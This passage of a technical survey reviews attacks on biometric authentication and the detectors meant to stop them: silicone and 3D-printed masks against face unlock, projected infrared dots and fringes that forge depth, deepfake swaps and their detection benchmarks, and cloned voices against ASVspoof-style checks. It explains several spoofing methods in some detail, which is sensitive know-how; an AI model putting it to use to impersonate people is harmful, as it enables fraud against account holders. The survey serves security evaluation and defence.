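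A time-of-flight camera measures how long infrared light takes to reach the face and return. In the same example, light from the nose would arrive about 0.17 billionths of a second before light from the cheek. A stereo camera finds the same feature in pictures from two lenses and uses the offset between its two positions to calculate the feature's distance. An attacker needs a different forgery for each of the three methods, since shifted dots, for instance, don't change how long light takes to travel.

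All three can produce a depth map (a picture whose pixels hold distances) or a point cloud (a list of x, y and z coordinates). A matcher can process a depth map with much the same kind of network used for photographs. Other networks work directly on a few thousand points from the cloud.

According to *DepthFake* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), most commercial systems use depth only to check that a real face is present, and compare identities using the colour picture because it has a higher resolution. In such a system, the shape can be that of any face. Apple uses shape for both purposes. Its phones convert depth maps and infrared pictures into a template to compare identities, and Apple's *Facial matching security* describes an additional network trained to resist photographs and masks.

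### Masks that copy the shape

Within days of the iPhone X's release, Bkav, the Vietnamese company behind the 2009 laptop demonstration, announced that a mask had unlocked one. The mask had a plastic frame covered in paper tape, a silicone nose, and paper eyes and mouth. Bkav estimated that it cost about $150, according to KQED. A Bkav vice-president showed the mask to Reuters several times and it seemed to work each time, according to Fortune's *A Researcher Says He Fooled Face ID on Apple's iPhone X* (2017). But he declined to enrol a face from scratch and repeat the test, saying that refining the mask could take up to nine hours.

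That refusal matters because Face ID updates its stored data. If a face narrowly fails to match and the user then enters the passcode, the phone takes another picture and adds it to the template. Someone who knew the passcode might therefore have trained the phone to accept the mask. There is no proof that Bkav did this, but enrolling a face afresh in front of observers would have made its claim much stronger. The magazine Wired tried several elaborate masks, and none unlocked the phone, although a make-up artist had spent 17 hours inserting eyebrow hairs.

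In 2018 a Forbes reporter, Thomas Brewster, had a model of his head 3D-printed. MacRumors' *3D Printed Head Fools Android Face Recognition, iPhone X 'Impenetrable'* (2018) reports that a studio photographed him with 50 cameras and made the head for just over £300. The head unlocked four Android phones but not the iPhone X. Gonzalez and Moles (2022), in *Facial Recognition Research*, got past the face unlock of five Android phones with flat and three-dimensional masks. Each phone failed for at least one of five people. Those phones relied on a single colour camera, so the results don't show how well depth sensing resists masks.

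In *UiAs*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) enrolled a real user on phones and tablets, then had someone else wear a realistic mask of that user. Mask attacks succeeded in 37%, 63% and 83% of attempts on phones from three makers and in 73% on tablets from a fourth, while flat copies always failed. The study describes only one custom silicone mask, modelled on one of the researchers, so these rates may reflect how well a single face was copied. Such a mask costs about $2,000.

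Chen and colleagues withheld the makers, models and sensors of the devices they tested. A device that resists flat copies doesn't necessarily measure depth, since Google's Pixels resist them using an ordinary image. The results therefore show that masks could unlock popular devices in 2026, but not whether those devices had depth cameras.

### A printed piece of another face

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, printed a coloured 3D piece instead of a full mask. It covers only part of the attacker's face, such as the area around the eyes and nose. They designed it to mislead the matcher while keeping a realistic shape to pass the liveness check.

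The obvious method is to let a program move thousands of points on the surface separately, but this tends to produce spikes and folds that work only on the network used to design them. Yang and colleagues used a statistical model of human faces instead:

shape = average shape + B_id · α + B_exp · β

colour = average colour + B_tex · τ

The B matrices describe common ways in which faces vary in identity, expression and colour. The lists α, β and τ contain 80, 64 and 80 numbers, so the program adjusts 224 values in total. The result still looks like part of a face. In digital tests, pieces designed using ArcFace misled a commercial matcher that had not been used in the design 87% of the time. Moving the points separately achieved 75%, and a flat patch designed to keep working when the view changes achieved 36%.

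In another digital test, the attack succeeded against the commercial matcher about 85% of the time when the program started from the victim's face and 42% of the time when it started from the attacker's. The program's output is therefore closer to a partial mask of the victim than to the abstract patterns on the 2016 spectacles.

Yang and colleagues then printed pieces for 50 pairs of attackers and victims. Four commercial liveness services, which judged pictures without measuring depth, each accepted between 41 and 48 of the 50. A harder test used two phones and two access-control systems that combined several sensors. The attack succeeded for 23 of 50 pairs on one device, and for 6, 7 and 3 of 10 pairs on the other three. Ten pairs are too few to rank the devices. The makers and specifications are secret, so no result can be tied to a particular type of depth camera.

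### Light that falsifies the measurement

*DepthFake* makes a flat photograph appear to have depth. A network estimates the shape of the victim's face from one photograph. A program then uses the structured-light formula to calculate where each infrared dot would appear on that face, and a projector shines the shifted dots onto a print. The camera measures the shifts correctly but calculates the surface of a face instead of a flat print. Wu and colleagues also added small white squares to the print to get past checks of the colour picture.

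The test used a commercial structured-light camera on a laboratory bench, connected to face authentication software from three vendors. Of the 50 users, 40 came from existing face collections and ten were volunteers. The attack succeeded in 79.4% of frames against depth checks alone. For depth and colour checks together, the paper's abstract gives 59.4%, but its results section gives 57.4%, which matches the average of the three programs. Once a picture had passed the liveness check, the matcher always accepted it, because the print showed the victim's real features.

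Wu and colleagues also tested a commercial access-control kit of a type used in Chinese airports and banks, but did not test any phones. The attack succeeded in 61% of frames on the kit, but they had to cover the kit's own dot projector. The attack required bulky equipment, a camera of the same model to copy the dot pattern from, and the software's liveness scores. In bench tests, the success rate fell to 30% when the attacker's projector was more than 6 cm to the side of the camera.

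A forged measurement can also target the matcher. In *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2023, Li, Li and colleagues attacked scanners that project stripes, or fringes, instead of dots. Such a scanner projects N striped pictures in turn, each slightly shifted, and records the brightness I_n of every pixel. It then calculates

φ = arctan( Σ I_n sin(2πn/N) / Σ I_n cos(2πn/N) )

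The phase φ gives a pixel's position within a stripe. The scanner also identifies the stripe, which determines the part of the projected pattern that lit the pixel, and then calculates the distance by triangulation. Altering the stripes with false light changes φ and moves points in the point cloud. The points can then appear in front of or behind the face, whereas a printed object can only produce points on its own surface.

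Li and colleagues adjusted the stripes of light projected onto the face until recognition networks misidentified the resulting point cloud. They allowed for head movements by averaging over random rotations and shifts. In simulation, evasion succeeded 95% of the time and impersonation 47%. With ten real people, the rates were 90% and 40%. One version of the attack altered the scanner's own stripes, while the other added light from a second projector, which is more realistic for an attacker without access to the scanner.

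As in the 2016 spectacles experiment, the networks only assigned each face a name from a fixed list. Evasion succeeded only 17% to 54% of the time on networks the attack hadn't been designed for. Li and colleagues built their own scanner from an industrial camera and home projectors, and used it about 1.5 metres from the face. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in the measurement method but doesn't demonstrate a working attack on a phone.

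### Random patterns and agreement between sensors

Wu and colleagues recommend changing the dot pattern at random. Their attack shifts the dots of a known pattern, so an attacker working from the wrong pattern would not produce a convincing face. The iPhone X already had a version of this defence when it came out. Apple's *FaceID Security Guide* describes over 30,000 infrared dots in a random pattern specific to each device, and a random order of 2D images and depth captures.

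Copying the pattern from another iPhone would therefore fail. An attacker with access to the victim's phone might be able to record its dots if they stay the same between uses, but would also have to switch the false light on and off in time with an unpredictable sequence. So the published version of *DepthFake* is unlikely to work on an iPhone, though nobody has reported testing it.

Another defence compares colour, infrared and depth, which should all show the same face in the same place. The attack succeeded less often against colour and depth together, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of lining up the false dots with the print. If a system also checked the infrared picture, an attacker would have to forge that too. The camera can also check how much of the scene has plausible depth, since a small projector may cover the face but not the background.

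Checking whether sensors agree is much less useful against masks. Yang and colleagues found that flat patches stood out in depth and infrared images, but their printed pieces looked much like real faces. A thermal camera adds little, because a worn mask warms up.

### Sensing living tissue

Chen and colleagues therefore developed a check that doesn't use the appearance of the face. Their prototype, UiAs, sends radio waves and high-pitched sound towards the face and analyses the echoes. Radio echoes depend partly on a material's electrical properties, and sound echoes on its density and stiffness. Skin and silicone differ in all these properties, but the shape of the face affects the echoes far more than the material does. Earlier methods worked on the people they had been trained on, but on new people one that used radio was right only 56% of the time and one that used sound only 51%, barely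 better than guessing.

UiAs removes much of the effect of shape by subtraction. Networks convert the echoes into comparable lists of numbers, each roughly the sum of a shape part g and a material part m:

(g + m_radio) − (g + m_sound) = m_radio − m_sound

The system then compares what remains with a reference for real skin. Without the subtraction, accuracy on new people fell from 93.25% to 53.25%.

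UiAs was 93.25% accurate, accepting 4.8% of masks and rejecting 8.7% of genuine faces. If its errors were independent of those of the phones and tablets in the mask test, adding it to those devices would cut the masks' average success rate from 64% to about 3%. But its rejection rate for genuine faces exceeds the 5% limit in the 2025 government rally.

The test was also small, with fourteen participants and, in the main test, one custom silicone mask. Participants sat about 20 cm from the sensors. Chen and colleagues also tried latex masks, resin masks and masks covered with moist facial sheets, and accuracy stayed above 92%. They did not test an attacker who transmits false radio or sound signals, and they left differences between sensor models to future work. The prototype used a separate radar board and ran its software on a server, so it is still far from being a phone component.

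### Animated heads made from photographs

Attackers no longer need a studio with 50 cameras to model a head. Gaussian splatting represents a head as many soft coloured blobs in 3D space, which a computer can draw from any angle. If the blobs are attached to an adjustable head model, the head can turn and change expression. *Splatshot* (2026) builds a 3D face from a single ordinary photograph, and *Source-Face Authenticity Detection for 3D Gaussian Heads Reconstructed from a Single Portrait* (2026) introduces a large collection of real and fake heads for training and testing detectors.

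*AEGIS* (2025) considers an attacker who uses such a head to fool a colour camera that asks the user to turn or change expression. The head can follow these prompts, unlike a fixed recording. The defence in *AEGIS* subtly changes the colours of the blobs so that matchers no longer recognise the person. It helps only if whoever makes the head applies it, and an impostor working from a stolen photograph has no reason to do so.

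A depth camera registers a 3D head model shown on a screen as a flat surface, however accurate the model is, so the attacker has to turn the model into a mask or add false depth. *DepthFake* did not attempt to project false dots onto a moving picture, which would require recalculating and realigning the dots for each frame.

The ghost attack puts a living face behind the reflected picture. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that even some 3D sensors can't distinguish the reflection from direct light. If infrared dots passed through the glass, the camera would measure the attacker's real face while the colour picture showed a blend with the victim's. A system that used depth only to check liveness might accept that combination, and one that also matched the face's shape would have a reason to reject it, but neither case has been tested.

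An attacker can also bypass the sensor and insert false data directly. *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication* (2026) studies this with AI-generated depth, though for systems that verify places rather than faces. The attacker's simplest option is to choose a service that accepts an ordinary colour camera. A bank can't require a depth camera if it wants customers with cheap phones or laptops to open accounts from home, so an animated head only has to look right on video.

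## Deepfakes and the first detectors, from 2018

Deepfakes include face swaps as well as animated heads. By 2018, free programs could swap faces on a home computer with a good graphics card. Researchers responded by training neural networks to tell the results from real recordings.

### How face swaps, reenactment and full synthesis work

A face swap puts person B's face onto person A in an existing picture or video. The early programs used autoencoders, networks that squeeze a picture into a short list of numbers (the encoder, E) and rebuild the picture from that list (the decoder, D). As Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues explain in *FaceForensics++* (2019), the program trains one shared encoder and a separate decoder for each person:

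D_A(E(picture of A)) ≈ picture of A

D_B(E(picture of B)) ≈ picture of B

The shared encoder tends to record what both people's pictures have in common, such as pose, expression and lighting, and each decoder learns one person's appearance. To make the fake, the program runs a picture of A through the encoder and then runs the output through B's decoder. The result, D_B(E(picture of A)), has B's face with A's pose and expression. Training takes about a day on one graphics processor for each pair of people, according to *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020).

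Newer programs need only one photograph of B and no extra training. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, describe one that takes B's embedding from a face matcher and inserts it into the network that redraws A. It was trained to bring the finished face's embedding as close as possible to B's, so a good swap scores high on a matcher. Fraudsters also use such programs live during identity checks.

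Reenactment keeps the target's face but changes its expression. The system in *FaceForensics++* fits a 3D model to the faces of an actor and the target. For each frame, it copies 76 numbers describing the actor's expression into the target's model, then draws the altered face over the original video.

Full synthesis needs no original recording. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network is trained to make pictures that a second network will classify as real, while the second is trained to distinguish them from real pictures. Diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs, start with random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture that fits a text description.

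### The traces they leave

Swaps and reenactments change only the face, so the program has to join the new face to the old picture. The border between them can show a sudden change in colour or features that don't line up. Some early swaps had two pairs of eyebrows when the replaced area stopped at eyebrow level. A fully synthetic picture has no such border.

Frequency patterns come from the way generators enlarge pictures. Many build a picture from a small grid of numbers that they double in size several times. Suppose the generator doubles a row of numbers by putting a zero after each one. If X(ω) is the strength of the pattern with frequency ω in the original row, the strength in the longer row is

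Y(ω) = X(2ω)

X repeats every 2π, so Y repeats every π. Each coarse pattern at ω therefore gains a copy at ω + π, where the brightness alternates almost from pixel to pixel. Later layers should filter out the copies, but a faint regular grid often remains. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) lists such patterns among the first traces that detectors used. For diffusion models, newer detectors look for traces of the noise removal.

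Deepfake videos can also show traces of manipulation in how the face moves. Many deepfake programs process each frame separately, which can make the face jitter. One method that Dolhansky and colleagues used produced convincing single frames but visible jumps between them, and another made the eyes wander in different directions.

A detector can also compare the video with the sound. A speaker's lips close for the sounds p, b and m, so the detector can check whether the mouth closes when those sounds occur. This doesn't work on silent clips, and a genuine film that has been dubbed would look suspicious.

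### What training teaches a detector

Engineers rarely program a detector to look for these traces. They show a network many pictures labelled real or fake and adjust it to reduce the average of

L = −[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

where p is the probability of forgery that the network gives, and y is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real picture. The network can reduce L by using any difference between the two sets, whether or not forgery caused it. If the fakes came from poorer video than the real pictures, a network could do well by recognising poor video. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

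Careful organisers try to keep detectors from relying on shortcuts. Gushchin and colleagues had a model describe real photographs, generated the fakes from those descriptions, and gave both sets similar resolutions, shapes and compression. Dolhansky and colleagues put the logo of YouTube deepfake channels on genuine videos only, which would expose a detector that had learned to treat it as a sign of forgery.

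For *FaceForensics++*, Rössler and colleagues took 1,000 YouTube videos and altered them with two face-swapping programs and one reenactment system. They trained detectors on 720 of the videos and tested them on 140 others. The table gives the share of correct answers, with 143 people, mostly computer science students, for comparison:

| | Raw video | Light compression | Heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|
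| Best network, face only | 99.4% | 97.5% | 85.5% |
| Same network, whole frame | 83.5% | 80.6% | 75.6% |
| Hand-designed statistics | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.4% |
| People | 72% | 71% | 61% |

The near-perfect score applies to raw video and to programs whose output the network was trained on. Rössler and colleagues also set a harder test of 700 images made with the same three methods. They resized and compressed the videos in undisclosed ways and picked a difficult frame from each, and the best network's accuracy fell to 78.3%.

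New forgery programs caused a much larger fall. Pirogov and Artemev, of the identity-check company Sumsub, made over 500,000 swaps with two newer programs and ran six published detectors on them. They measured the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine picture, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The *FaceForensics++* detector reached 0.52 on one program's swaps and 0.57 on the other's. Two of the other five also stayed below 0.6 on both.

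A detector called SBI did best, scoring 0.96 on one program and 0.76 on the other. Like the University of Ljubljana's morph detector, it learned from simulated blending errors instead of actual fakes. Its designers made each example by blending altered copies of a single real photograph.

### Fakes collected from the internet

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ended in 2020, was the first large test of detectors in which the test videos were kept from entrants and included material from the internet. The company had paid 3,426 people to let it film them and alter their faces. Entrants could train on about 119,000 ten-second clips, 100,000 of them fake. The final test used 10,000 other clips, half of them fake. Half of the 10,000 came from the internet and the rest from Facebook's own recordings.

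The winner of Facebook's contest, among 2,114 teams, classified about 65% of the hidden videos correctly. Facebook ranked entries by average log loss, which is 0.69 for a detector that gives every video a 50% chance of being fake. The winning network scored 0.20 on Facebook's own clips but 0.66 on clips from the internet, barely better than answering 50% every time. Log loss heavily penalises confident errors, so it makes the detectors look slightly worse than they were at ranking fake videos above real ones. The best AUC, which measures that ranking, was 0.734 on the internet clips, clearly better than guessing but too low to rely on.

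Later tests used only fakes that had circulated publicly. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* collected recent ones from the web and found accuracy well below what vendors advertised, according to Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*. At Purdue University, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, gathered 232 political images and 173 political videos from social media, with labels backed by journalists or fact-checkers. These are the best results for each type of tool:

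| Type of tool | AUC, images | AUC, videos |
|---|---|---|
| Academic detectors | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Detectors from a US military research programme | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Commercial detectors | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| General AI models that accept pictures | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The military programme had ended some time earlier, and its detectors targeted older generators. Both figures in the last row are for OpenAI's GPT-5. Lin and colleagues suggest that web search may have helped the paid models. If so, part of the score came from looking up fakes that someone had already exposed, which wouldn't help with a new fake.

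Most of the collection was fake, so a program that called everything fake would have correctly classified about 86% of the images and 82% of the videos. Only four of the nine commercial tools beat that on images, and none of the three tested on videos did. The figures imply that the collection held only about 32 genuine images and 32 genuine videos, too few to rank tools whose scores are close.

### Results in 2026

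Two contests at NTIRE, a yearly workshop on image restoration, tested how well detectors work on damaged images. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) used face swaps and reenactments that had been blurred, compressed, covered with noise or overlaid with a second image. On the public test of 1,000 images, the winning team, ShallowReal, had an AUC of 0.92, and the last of the 14 teams had 0.60. The winner's score hardly changed on a second test that added one forgery method and two kinds of damage. The leading teams started with very large networks pretrained on huge image collections and trained them further on heavily damaged faces.

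Gushchin and colleagues ran the other contest, on fully synthetic pictures from 42 generators. ShallowReal entered almost the same network that had won the face contest and came ninth. The network's AUC on undamaged pictures was 0.995, almost equal to the winner's 0.997, but on damaged pictures it was only 0.834, compared with the winner's 0.972.

The organisers kept many of the newest generators out of the official training set to test whether detectors could handle unfamiliar ones. But teams could add their own data, and the winner trained on images from several leading commercial generators. Its score is therefore weaker evidence of how well a detector would work on future generators.

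*VendorBench-100* compared 36 tools on 100 images, 79 fake and 21 genuine, which Deshmukh and colleagues chose to be difficult. These are the results for the five commercial detectors at a threshold of 0.5:

| Tool | AUC | Fakes caught | Genuine images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 0.98 | 99% | 3 of 21 |
| TruthScan | 0.92 | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 0.90 | 30% | 0 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 0.89 | 84% | 2 of 21 |
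| Sightengine | 0.70 | 25% | 0 of 21 |

TruthScan and Hive generally scored fakes higher than real images, but about two thirds of the fakes scored below the threshold and were missed. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but a customer needs a good set of labelled examples to choose one.

The table covers too few images to establish how often these tools flag genuine images as fake. A tool with no false alarms in 21 images could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 13%, at 95% confidence. The choice of fakes affects the results just as much. Hive caught 30% of the fakes here but about 82% of the fake political images in the Purdue test a year earlier. Deshmukh and colleagues present their collection as a stress test, not an estimate of accuracy in everyday use.

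### Large pictures, small edits and recompression

A phone photograph may be 4,000 pixels wide, while many detectors accept only images 224 to 512 pixels wide. If the photograph is shrunk to 224 pixels, each new pixel spans the width of about 18 old ones. The finest pattern the smaller image can hold repeats every two pixels, or about every 36 in the original. The pixel-to-pixel grid that a generator leaves is far finer, so it disappears, and an edit 40 pixels wide shrinks to about two.

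*Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations* (2023) also attributes the harm from shrinking to this loss of information. That loss may partly explain why, in the *FaceForensics++* table, the same network was right 99.4% of the time on the face alone but 83.5% of the time on the whole frame, shrunk to fit.

Cropping keeps the fine detail but may leave out the edit. A 512-pixel square covers about 2% of a photograph measuring 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. The software could examine all 48 squares needed to cover the photograph and report the most suspicious one, but each square adds another chance of a false alarm. If that chance were 1% for each square, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the photograph would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or 38%. Squares from one photograph resemble each other, so the real figure would probably be lower, though still well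 above 1%.

As a compromise, one team in the NTIRE face contest averaged the scores of the most suspicious tenth of the squares and combined the result with networks that processed the full image. Averaging can still dilute the evidence of a very small edit. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) tested three detectors on photographs in which a generator had replaced only part of the scene, and their AUCs were between 0.57 and 0.68. Compressing the pictures hardly changed these scores, so small, well-made edits are hard to detect even in a clean file.

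Social media platforms commonly shrink uploads and compress them again. JPEG, the usual image format, saves space by storing fine patterns less precisely or dropping them, and many detectors rely on those patterns. Nearly 87% of the images in the Purdue collection were in the 480p or 720p classes. Compressing the collection's images further made little difference to most detectors, probably because the platforms had already degraded them.

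Pirogov and Artemev measured several kinds of processing separately. They shrank the fakes to 128 pixels, compressed them as JPEGs at quality 75, or ran them through a network that sharpens faces and smooths skin. These are the AUCs on swaps from one of the two programs:

| Detector | Unaltered | Shrunk | Compressed | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBI | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| MAT | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
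| CADDM | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| RECCE | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| M2TR | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| *FaceForensics++* | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

Shrinking lowered SBI's score the most, as it blurs the borders SBI is designed to detect. SBI scored 0.39, worse than guessing, because it tended to rate the shrunken fakes as less likely to be fake than real photographs. Enhancement had a similar effect on the *FaceForensics++* detector.

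Some scores may have risen because Pirogov and Artemev altered only the fakes. A detector that reacts to compression could then separate the two sets without finding any sign of a swap, so the higher scores don't show that processing makes forgeries easier to recognise. A platform compresses genuine pictures too, which would remove that advantage. The table therefore better reflects a forger processing a fake before sending it than a platform processing everything it receives.

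JPEG AI, a new file format, compresses pictures with a neural network, which can leave traces like those of an image generator. *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024) warns that detectors could therefore mistake genuine photographs for fakes.

### When fakes are rare

As with liveness checks and morph detectors, most alarms are false when fakes are rare. If a share π of all items is fake, and the detector catches a share r of the fakes and wrongly flags a share f of the genuine items, then

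share of alarms that are right = πr / ( πr + (1 − π)f )

Suppose 1 item in 1,000 is fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine items. Among 100,000 items, it catches 90 of the 100 fakes and flags 999 of the 99,900 genuine items, so only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are correct. Dolhansky and colleagues thought fewer than one video in a million might be a deepfake. At one in a million, only about one alarm in 11,000 would be correct.

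Few detectors are as good as the one in this example. If the scores of real and fake items follow bell curves of equal width, a detector needs an AUC of 0.995 to catch 90% of fakes with 1% false alarms. On the same assumption, the winner of the NTIRE face contest, which had an AUC of 0.92, would catch about 37% at that false-alarm rate.

If 1 item in 1,000 is fake, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be right. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector achieves this would require testing it on over 3,000 genuine items with no false alarms, and *VendorBench-100* had 21 genuine items.

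But if a newsroom or court checks only files already under suspicion, and half of those are fake, 99% of the same detector's alarms are correct. Its result can then be one piece of evidence alongside the file's history and witness accounts.

Supporters of detection also point out that watermarks and signatures work only if someone adds them. Forgers can choose tools that add neither, and billions of older files have no mark. Deshmukh and colleagues call detectors "the only recourse" for such material. This is a strong argument for having detectors, but it doesn't make them more accurate. Many old files are small, heavily compressed copies that have lost the traces a detector needs.

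## Cloned and altered voices, from 2019

Cloning programs can now imitate a voice closely enough to pass a bank's identity check by phone, although one provider has assured customers that "No one else has a voice just like you" (quoted in Kassis and Hengartner, 2021, *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*). The bank has only the sound of the call to examine, and that sound has lost much of its detail on the line.

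### How a voice is cloned

*WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as using one or a few recordings of a person to produce a recording of that person reading a given text. In a common design, one network turns the original recordings into an embedding, much as a speaker verifier does. A second network combines the embedding with the text to produce a spectrogram, a grid of the strength of each frequency at each moment. A third, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into a sound wave. Some newer systems instead represent the original recordings as a sequence of codes from an audio compression program, and continue the sequence with codes for the new words.

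Voice conversion starts from a recording of the attacker speaking. It keeps the words and replaces the voice.

In 2021 Kassis and Hengartner assumed that an attacker needed about 15 minutes of the victim's speech. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report in *ASVspoof 5* that a few seconds are enough, and that listeners can no longer tell the best synthetic speech from real recordings.

### Two checks and one decision

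Because a good clone can match the enrolled customer's voice, voice systems add a synthetic-speech detector to the speaker verifier. The detector checks for signs that the speech was generated, regardless of who is speaking. The system accepts a caller only if both checks pass, so the verifier should stop a thief using their own voice and the detector should stop one using a clone.

Researchers usually summarise either check by its equal error rate (EER), the rate at the threshold where the false acceptance rate (FAR) equals the false rejection rate (FRR). For a detector, the FAR is the share of fakes accepted and the FRR is the share of genuine recordings rejected, so a detector with an EER of 5% accepts 5 in 100 fakes and rejects 5 in 100 genuine recordings. For a verifier, the FAR is the share of other people's voices accepted.

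The EER is a limited guide to real use because the two errors rarely do equal harm and because finding the threshold takes a labelled test set, which a bank doesn't have for incoming calls. ASVspoof 5, the latest in a series of public contests for these detectors, showed how much the threshold matters. Its organisers calculated a weighted error, 1.9 × FRR + FAR, at both the best possible threshold and one fixed in advance (−ln 1.9 ≈ −0.64). The fixed threshold suits scores that are positive for genuine speech and negative for fakes. The entry with the lowest EER, 2.59%, gave only scores between 0 and 1, so it would have accepted every fake at that threshold. Wang and colleagues show that a simple rescaling of the scores largely fixes this.

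Separate scores for the verifier and the detector can also mislead. A clone that fools the detector but doesn't sound like the customer can't open the account, and the genuine callers that each check rejects add up. ASVspoof 5 therefore also scored complete systems by a joint cost:

1.58 × genuine users rejected + 0.16 × strangers accepted + 0.84 × clones accepted

Each quantity is a share of its own group, so a system that accepted every caller would score 1. The weights are based on the assumption that 5% of calls use cloned voices, that about 1% come from strangers using their own voices, and that accepting an impostor is ten times as bad as rejecting a customer.

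Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper also titled *ASVspoof 5*, report that the organisers' verifier had an equal error rate of 5% against ordinary strangers and a much higher one against clones. Its joint cost was 0.69 without a useful detector and 0.68 with a detector that had done well in previous contests. The best complete system reached 0.08.

### ASVspoof from 2015 to 2024

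Early researchers tested their detectors on private collections with few kinds of attack, which made results hard to compare, according to *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019). The ASVspoof contests gave everyone the same recordings. These were the best equal error rates:

| Contest | Fakes | Best EER |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Synthetic and converted speech | 1.2% |
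| 2017 | Recordings played back to a microphone | 6.7% |
| 2019 | Synthetic and converted speech, now including neural networks | 0.2% |
| 2019 | Simulated playback | 0.4% |
| 2021 | The 2019 fakes, sent over telephone and internet calls | 1.3% |
| 2021 | Compressed files, including fakes from new sources | 15.6% |
| 2021 | Real playback in real rooms | 24.3% |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024), contest data only | New generators, some with adversarial changes | 8.6% |
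| ASVspoof 5 (2024), outside data allowed | The same | 2.6% |

The rates don't form a single trend because the tests changed, but some neighbouring rows can usefully be compared. Telephone coding alone raised the best error rate from 0.2% to 1.3%, which was still low. New sources of fakes raised it far more. The low error rate for simulated playback in 2019 was also a poor predictor of the rate for playback in real rooms.

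For ASVspoof 5, the organisers replaced studio recordings of about 100 people with recordings that almost 2,000 people made at home on their own equipment. The people who built the fakes could test and tune them against sample verifiers and detectors before the contest. The organisers also cut the silence from the beginning and end of each test recording so that detectors couldn't use it to spot fakes. Two detectors that had done well in earlier contests had equal error rates of 29% and 36%.

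Most of the best entries that used outside data relied on large networks already trained on huge collections of ordinary speech. Among entries limited to the contest's data, the hardest fake to detect came from an old program that joins snippets of recorded speech, so training on modern fakes didn't prepare a detector for older ones. The same program's output was among the easiest to detect for entries that used outside data.

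Detectors had the most difficulty with speech compressed by neural networks, followed by speech with telephone-quality coding. A neural codec rebuilds speech with a network much like a vocoder, so a real person's voice can have the same traces as a fake. Wang and colleagues suggest the field may have to reconsider what counts as fake speech.

### Testing on other recordings

After the contest, four of the five best teams that used outside data ran their unchanged detectors on other collections, using 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings from each. One of these collections contains clips of 58 celebrities and politicians from social media and video sites.

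| Test recordings | EERs of the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3–26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 13.1–25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed files | 10.6–14.9% |
| Clips from the internet | 6.9–14.7% |

These detectors did worse on the 2019 fakes than on newer and supposedly harder ones, although the best detector in 2019 had made almost no errors on them. The detectors seem to have learned features specific to one collection along with the general signs of synthesis. Wang and colleagues trained another detector on various mixtures of the contests' data and tested it on 14 collections. The best mixture still gave an average EER of 11%, ranging from under 2% to almost 26% across the collections.

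ASVspoof 5 was still the latest edition in June 2026, according to *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026), but other contests have continued to test detectors. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on over 100,000 recordings in English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese, including two regional varieties. The fakes came from ten recent speech generators. The organisers put genuine and fake recordings through the same random mix of compression, echo, background noise and telephone-like filtering.

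The best team had an equal error rate (EER) of 5.1%. A published detector trained on the 2019 contest data had an EER of 42.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team that led the preparatory round saw its EER rise from 1.3% to 5.7% in the final round. The result may not fully apply to bank fraud, because about 43% of the fakes used the stock voices of commercial services instead of imitating a particular person.

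WildSpoof, another recent contest, scored speaker verifiers and spoofing detectors together. *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* (Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry with a joint error score of 0.05 on the recordings used to track progress and 0.22 on the final test recordings.

### Changes too quiet to hear

The fakes in most of these tests came from programs designed simply to produce good speech. An attacker can also add a small change δ to a recording x so that a network misjudges it, as with adversarial pictures. In sound, the limit on the change can follow human hearing. A loud tone hides quieter sounds close to it in pitch and time, an effect called masking, so the attacker keeps

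|Δ(t, f)| ≤ H(t, f)

where Δ(t, f) is the strength of the added sound at time t and frequency f, and H(t, f) is the level below which a listener wouldn't notice it. In 2019, *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* used this limit to make a program transcribe words that listeners didn't hear. MP3 compression also uses masking, to decide which sounds to discard, so it can strip out much of what an attacker hides in this way.

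Playing the sound through a loudspeaker weakens the attack too. The microphone receives

y = h ∗ (x + δ) + n

where n is background noise and h describes how the loudspeaker and the room's echoes smear the sound over time (the operation ∗ is called convolution). Carefully timed changes may no longer line up. A telephone line typically carries only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz and compresses what remains, so any change outside that band disappears.

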